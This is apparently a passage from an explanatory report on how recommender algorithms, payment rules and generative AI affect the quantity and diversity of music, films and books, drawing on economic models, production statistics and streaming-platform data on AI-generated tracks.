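Here cos θ is the cosine similarity between the two groups' tastes. If β is at or below β*, there is an equilibrium with a single genre, meaning that no producer could gain by making something else. If β is above β*, every equilibrium of the kind studied has several genres. β* rises as the groups' tastes become more alike, because it is easier to please both with the same work. It is 2 when the groups have nothing in common, 4 when their similarity is 0.5, and 20 when it is 0.9.

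The number of producers does not affect the dividing line, so the arrival of many new artists would not create new genres by itself. Cutting all costs by the same proportion would not create them either. If every book cost half as much to write, the romantic thriller would still cost the same relative to the two separate novels, and authors would compete by writing better books. A tool that made it much easier to excel at everything at once would lower β, which favours a single genre. Producers have a reason to resist that, because in this model they make no profit when they all work in one genre but can profit when they specialise.

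The model uses the tastes that the platform infers, so its results also depend on how well the recommender tells readers apart. Suppose β is 3. If the system fully distinguishes crime readers from romance readers, the dividing line is 2, and authors specialise because β is above it. If a cruder system blurs the groups, so that their inferred tastes have a similarity of 0.5, the dividing line rises to 4, and authors can all settle on the same hybrid. A system that treats everyone as the average reader rewards only one genre. An LLM-driven recommender that recognises unusual tastes could therefore encourage unusual work.

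That prediction depends on the generous assumptions that the platform knows both the users and the works perfectly, that everyone consumes what it recommends, and that a popular work has no advantage over an unknown one. Real recommenders often favour established works, which reduces the reward for serving a niche. The exponent β would also be hard to estimate for a real song or film.

*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) models what happens when every creator can use the same generative AI system. In equilibrium, no creator strictly prefers to work by hand, and the mix of content changes unless the AI system exactly reproduces the mix people would have made without it. For example, if 30% of songs would have been jazz but the AI system makes jazz only 10% of the time, none of the payment schemes in the paper would fully restore the original mix. The AI system causes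 this distortion even if the recommender stays the same.

### More songs, films, series and books

*How Digitization Has Created a Golden Age of Music, Movies, Books* (Waldfogel, 2017) assembled counts of new works in the United States from several databases, and these show an enormous long-run increase in production.

| New works per year | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Songs (MusicBrainz) | About 50,000 in 1988 | Almost 350,000 in 2007 |
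| Feature films produced (IMDb) | About 500 in 1990 | Nearly 3,000 in 2010 |
| Self-published books (Bowker) | About 85,000 in 2008 | Almost 400,000 in 2012 |
| Television series (epguides.com) | About 100 in 2000 | More than 250 by the mid-2010s |

Some of the growth may reflect more complete data, since database volunteers are more likely to list an obscure recent song than an obscure old one. Other sources show a smaller rise for music, though still a tripling between 2000 and 2010.

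Works from outside the big companies also became more successful. Independent labels' share of top-selling albums rose from about 12% to 35% between 2000 and 2010, and independent films' share of cinema and DVD revenue rose from 20% to about 40% between 2000 and 2012. Self-published books made up none of the best-sellers in 2007 but more than 10% in 2014, including over 40% of those in romance. This shows that more kinds of people and companies could reach an audience, but not that their work was different, because an independent label can release an album that sounds just like a major label's.

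Waldfogel argues that the extra works are valuable because nobody can reliably predict hits. Suppose a label expects five albums to sell 9,000, 7,000, 5,000, 4,000 and 3,000 copies, but they would actually sell 4,000, 8,000, 3,000, 10,000 and 2,000. If high costs limit the label to albums it expects to sell at least 5,000 copies, it doesn't release the best-seller. If lower costs reduce the cut-off to 3,000, it releases all five. If its forecasts had been perfect, the two extra albums would have been the least popular. Waldfogel reports an estimate that, because hits are unpredictable, the tripling of new music benefited listeners about 20 times as much as a longer tail of predictably unpopular songs would have.

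Recommenders could strengthen or weaken this benefit. Testing a song by playing it ten times on a radio station with 100,000 listeners takes a million listens, while a streaming service can test it on far fewer people. But Waldfogel also warns that early success can lead to more success, so a song with an unlucky start may never recover. A studio that finances only the projects it expects to succeed, based on its data, would also miss some of the surprise hits.

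Film budgets are better evidence of whether people are making different kinds of work. Benner and Waldfogel (2023), in *Changing the channel*, found growth in films with budgets between $100,000 and $10 million, intended for small audiences and released through digital channels. Newcomers made most of these films. By comparison, major studios' films cost an average of $106 million in 2007. Blockbusters and very cheap films also became more numerous, so the films in the middle did not replace either. This pattern resembles the later shift in Netflix viewing towards mid-popularity titles, although that shift concerns popularity rather than budget.

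More recently, LLMs have increased the number of books. New e-books on Amazon rose from 80,000–100,000 a month in 2020 and early 2021 to about 300,000 by late 2025, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) used a detector and found AI-written text in more than half of 2025's releases. Average quality, measured by how much people used the books, declined. But the number of modestly good books rose, and AI books increased the benefit to readers by an estimated 7% in 2025. Most of the quality gap between AI and human books came from differences between the authors who used AI and those who did not. None of these figures measures whether the new books resemble one another.

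### Is popular music becoming more alike?

Studies that compare the sound of recordings disagree about whether music has become more uniform. In *Measuring the Evolution of Contemporary Western Popular Music*, Serrà, Corral and colleagues (2012) analysed about 464,000 recordings from 1955 to 2010 and found that pitch sequences became less varied, timbres became more uniform and recordings became louder. This is the strongest evidence that music has come to sound more alike, and it covers far more than the hits.

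*The evolution of popular music* (Mauch, MacCallum and colleagues, 2015) analysed 30-second clips of about 17,000 songs from the American Hot 100 between 1960 and 2010 and found no steady loss of variety. Variety fell until the mid-1980s and then recovered. The two studies used different songs and musical features, so both can be right. For example, songs could share a narrower set of chord changes while the charts included more styles.

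Both studies end in 2010, and Spotify did not launch in the United States until 2011, so they offer little evidence about recommendation. They do show that music was already changing in several directions, which is why a simple comparison of songs before and after streaming would be risky.

Local music has fared better than critics of globalisation might expect. In *Pop Internationalism*, Ferreira and Waldfogel (2013) studied charts from 22 countries between 1960 and 2007 and found that listeners favoured music from their own country, a preference that had grown sharply in the last decade of the data. They suggest that national policies such as radio quotas may explain part of the increase.

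*Cultural Divergence in Popular Music* (Bello and Garcia, 2021) covers the streaming period with Spotify charts from 39 countries, beginning in 2017. Over the next few years, more songs, artists and labels reached the charts, and countries' charts became less alike. People within a country could still have become more alike in what they listened to. If ten countries stop sharing the same ten hits and each takes up ten local ones, the number of hits rises from 10 to 100, even if everyone within a country still listens to the same songs. Charts also show what people chose from the available music, so a country could chart more local songs without its musicians making a wider range of them.

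### AI-generated music on streaming services

The latest and fastest change in supply is the growth of fully AI-generated songs. Deezer, a French streaming service, has been using software to detect them since the start of 2025. The table combines its figures from Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* (2025), ChannelNews' *AI Music Floods Streaming Platforms* (2026) and a company announcement, Wendel (2026), *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. The last column is calculated from the other two.

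| Date | AI-generated tracks a day | Share of uploads | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| October 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | Roughly 90,000 |

Uploads of AI-generated tracks have increased ninefold, while other uploads have hardly changed. So far, AI songs seem to have added to human music rather than replaced it, at least by number of tracks. The figures are rounded, though, and the other uploads include tracks that people made with some help from AI.

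People listen to very little AI-generated music. Wendel reports that AI-generated tracks account for 1–3% of streams on Deezer, and that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, usually because bots played the songs to collect royalties. If 85% is typical, real people's listening to AI-generated tracks makes up only about 0.15–0.45% of all streams. Half of each day's new tracks can therefore be AI-generated without much effect on the variety of what people hear.

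Yet in October 2026, nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists, according to *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026). Such tracks could still be a tiny share of listening. If one saved song in 500 is AI-generated, someone with 400 saved songs has about a 55% chance (1 − 0.998^400) of having at least one. In the accompanying survey of eight countries, 74% of streaming users thought they had no AI-generated tracks, although they were not the same people as the new subscribers.

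Listening is also low partly because Deezer keeps these songs out of its recommendations, with more than 42 million excluded between January 2025 and August 2026. The 1–3% measures how much people play AI music when the recommender does not suggest it, and the figure could be much higher on a service that treated all songs alike. The Velvet Sundown, an AI project that posed as a human band, got millions of streams within weeks in summer 2025. Its songs appeared in some users' Discover Weekly playlists on Spotify, according to Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026).

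Spotify has since changed its rules so that artists with its "AI Persona" label appear in listeners' feeds only if the listener follows or searches for them. The label indicates whether the artist is a real person, not how the music was made, so a human artist can still release AI-generated songs without it (Spotify, 2026). In October, Spotify also said that it had kept more than 50 million spam or "slop" tracks out of recommendations in 2026 and had separately removed more than 75 million from the service (EconoTimes, *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations*, 2026). These totals include other kinds of spam and do not measure how much people listened to the tracks.

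Uploads to Deezer kept rising after it stopped recommending AI music. Recommendation may still influence supply, because uploaders usually send a song to many services at once and may earn money on the others.

### Why recommendation is hard to blame or credit

Payment rules can change music even if the recommender stays the same. Spotify, Apple Music and several other services divide a pool of money by each artist's share of streams (Michigan Public, *AI music is flooding streaming platforms*, 2026). An hour of listening produces 15 streams if the songs are four minutes long and 30 if they are two minutes long. This gives artists a reason to write shorter songs, so either payment rules or recommendation algorithms could have caused the trend towards new song structures that Jagadeesan and colleagues mention.

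Payment also explains much of the AI music. Spotify's payments for music grew from $1 billion in 2014 to $10 billion in 2024, and the company says in *Fighting Impersonation, Spam, and Deception* that sums this large attract abuse. Someone can collect these payments without a recommender by uploading thousands of songs and having bots play them.

Waldfogel attributes the earlier growth in new works mainly to cheap production. A traditional launch for a new artist's album cost about $1 million, while an artist could put a song on iTunes for about $10. Digital cameras good enough for a professional-looking film cost a few thousand dollars, about 1% of the price of the older equipment. The timing supports this explanation for music, since most of the growth in his song counts came before Spotify existed. But online shops already had recommenders by then, and may have made it more worthwhile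 to produce for a niche.

Marketing became more global over the same years, so a label can now promote a song in dozens of countries on its release day. That campaign may contribute more to a worldwide hit than any algorithm does. Generative tools can also make work more alike without a recommender. 刘 describes a study of more than 400,000 scientific articles, which found that the articles had become more similar in content and style since ChatGPT's release. If pop lyrics showed the same trend, a researcher who looked only at streaming services might wrongly blame the recommender. 刘 also cites the anthropologist Alberto Acerbi's view that small new cultures keep emerging even as some broad measures of diversity, such as the number of languages, decline.

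To separate these causes, a service would have to change the recommender and the payment rules independently. Suppose it operates in 40 countries where musicians sing mainly in local languages for local listeners. It randomly chooses ten countries to get a new recommender, ten to get new payment rules, ten to get both and ten to get neither. Three years later, researchers measure how similar each country's new songs are to one another. These results are invented:

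| | Old payment rules | New payment rules |
|---|---|---|
| Old recommender | Similarity up 1% | Similarity up 4% |
| New recommender | Similarity up 2% | Similarity up 7% |

Cheap equipment and AI tools reach all 40 countries, so the 1% rise in countries where the service changed nothing includes their effect. The new recommender alone adds 1 percentage point, and the new payment rules alone add 3. Together they add 6, which is 2 more than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because musicians copy promoted songs more eagerly when the pay is better. A study of one country where both changed at once would find only the total.

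A music service could randomly choose some new artists and recommend them more often for a year. Researchers could then check whether these artists release more music than new artists who weren't chosen, and whether their later songs become more like the ones the service promotes. This experiment would not show what happens when thousands of other musicians hear those songs and start to copy them.
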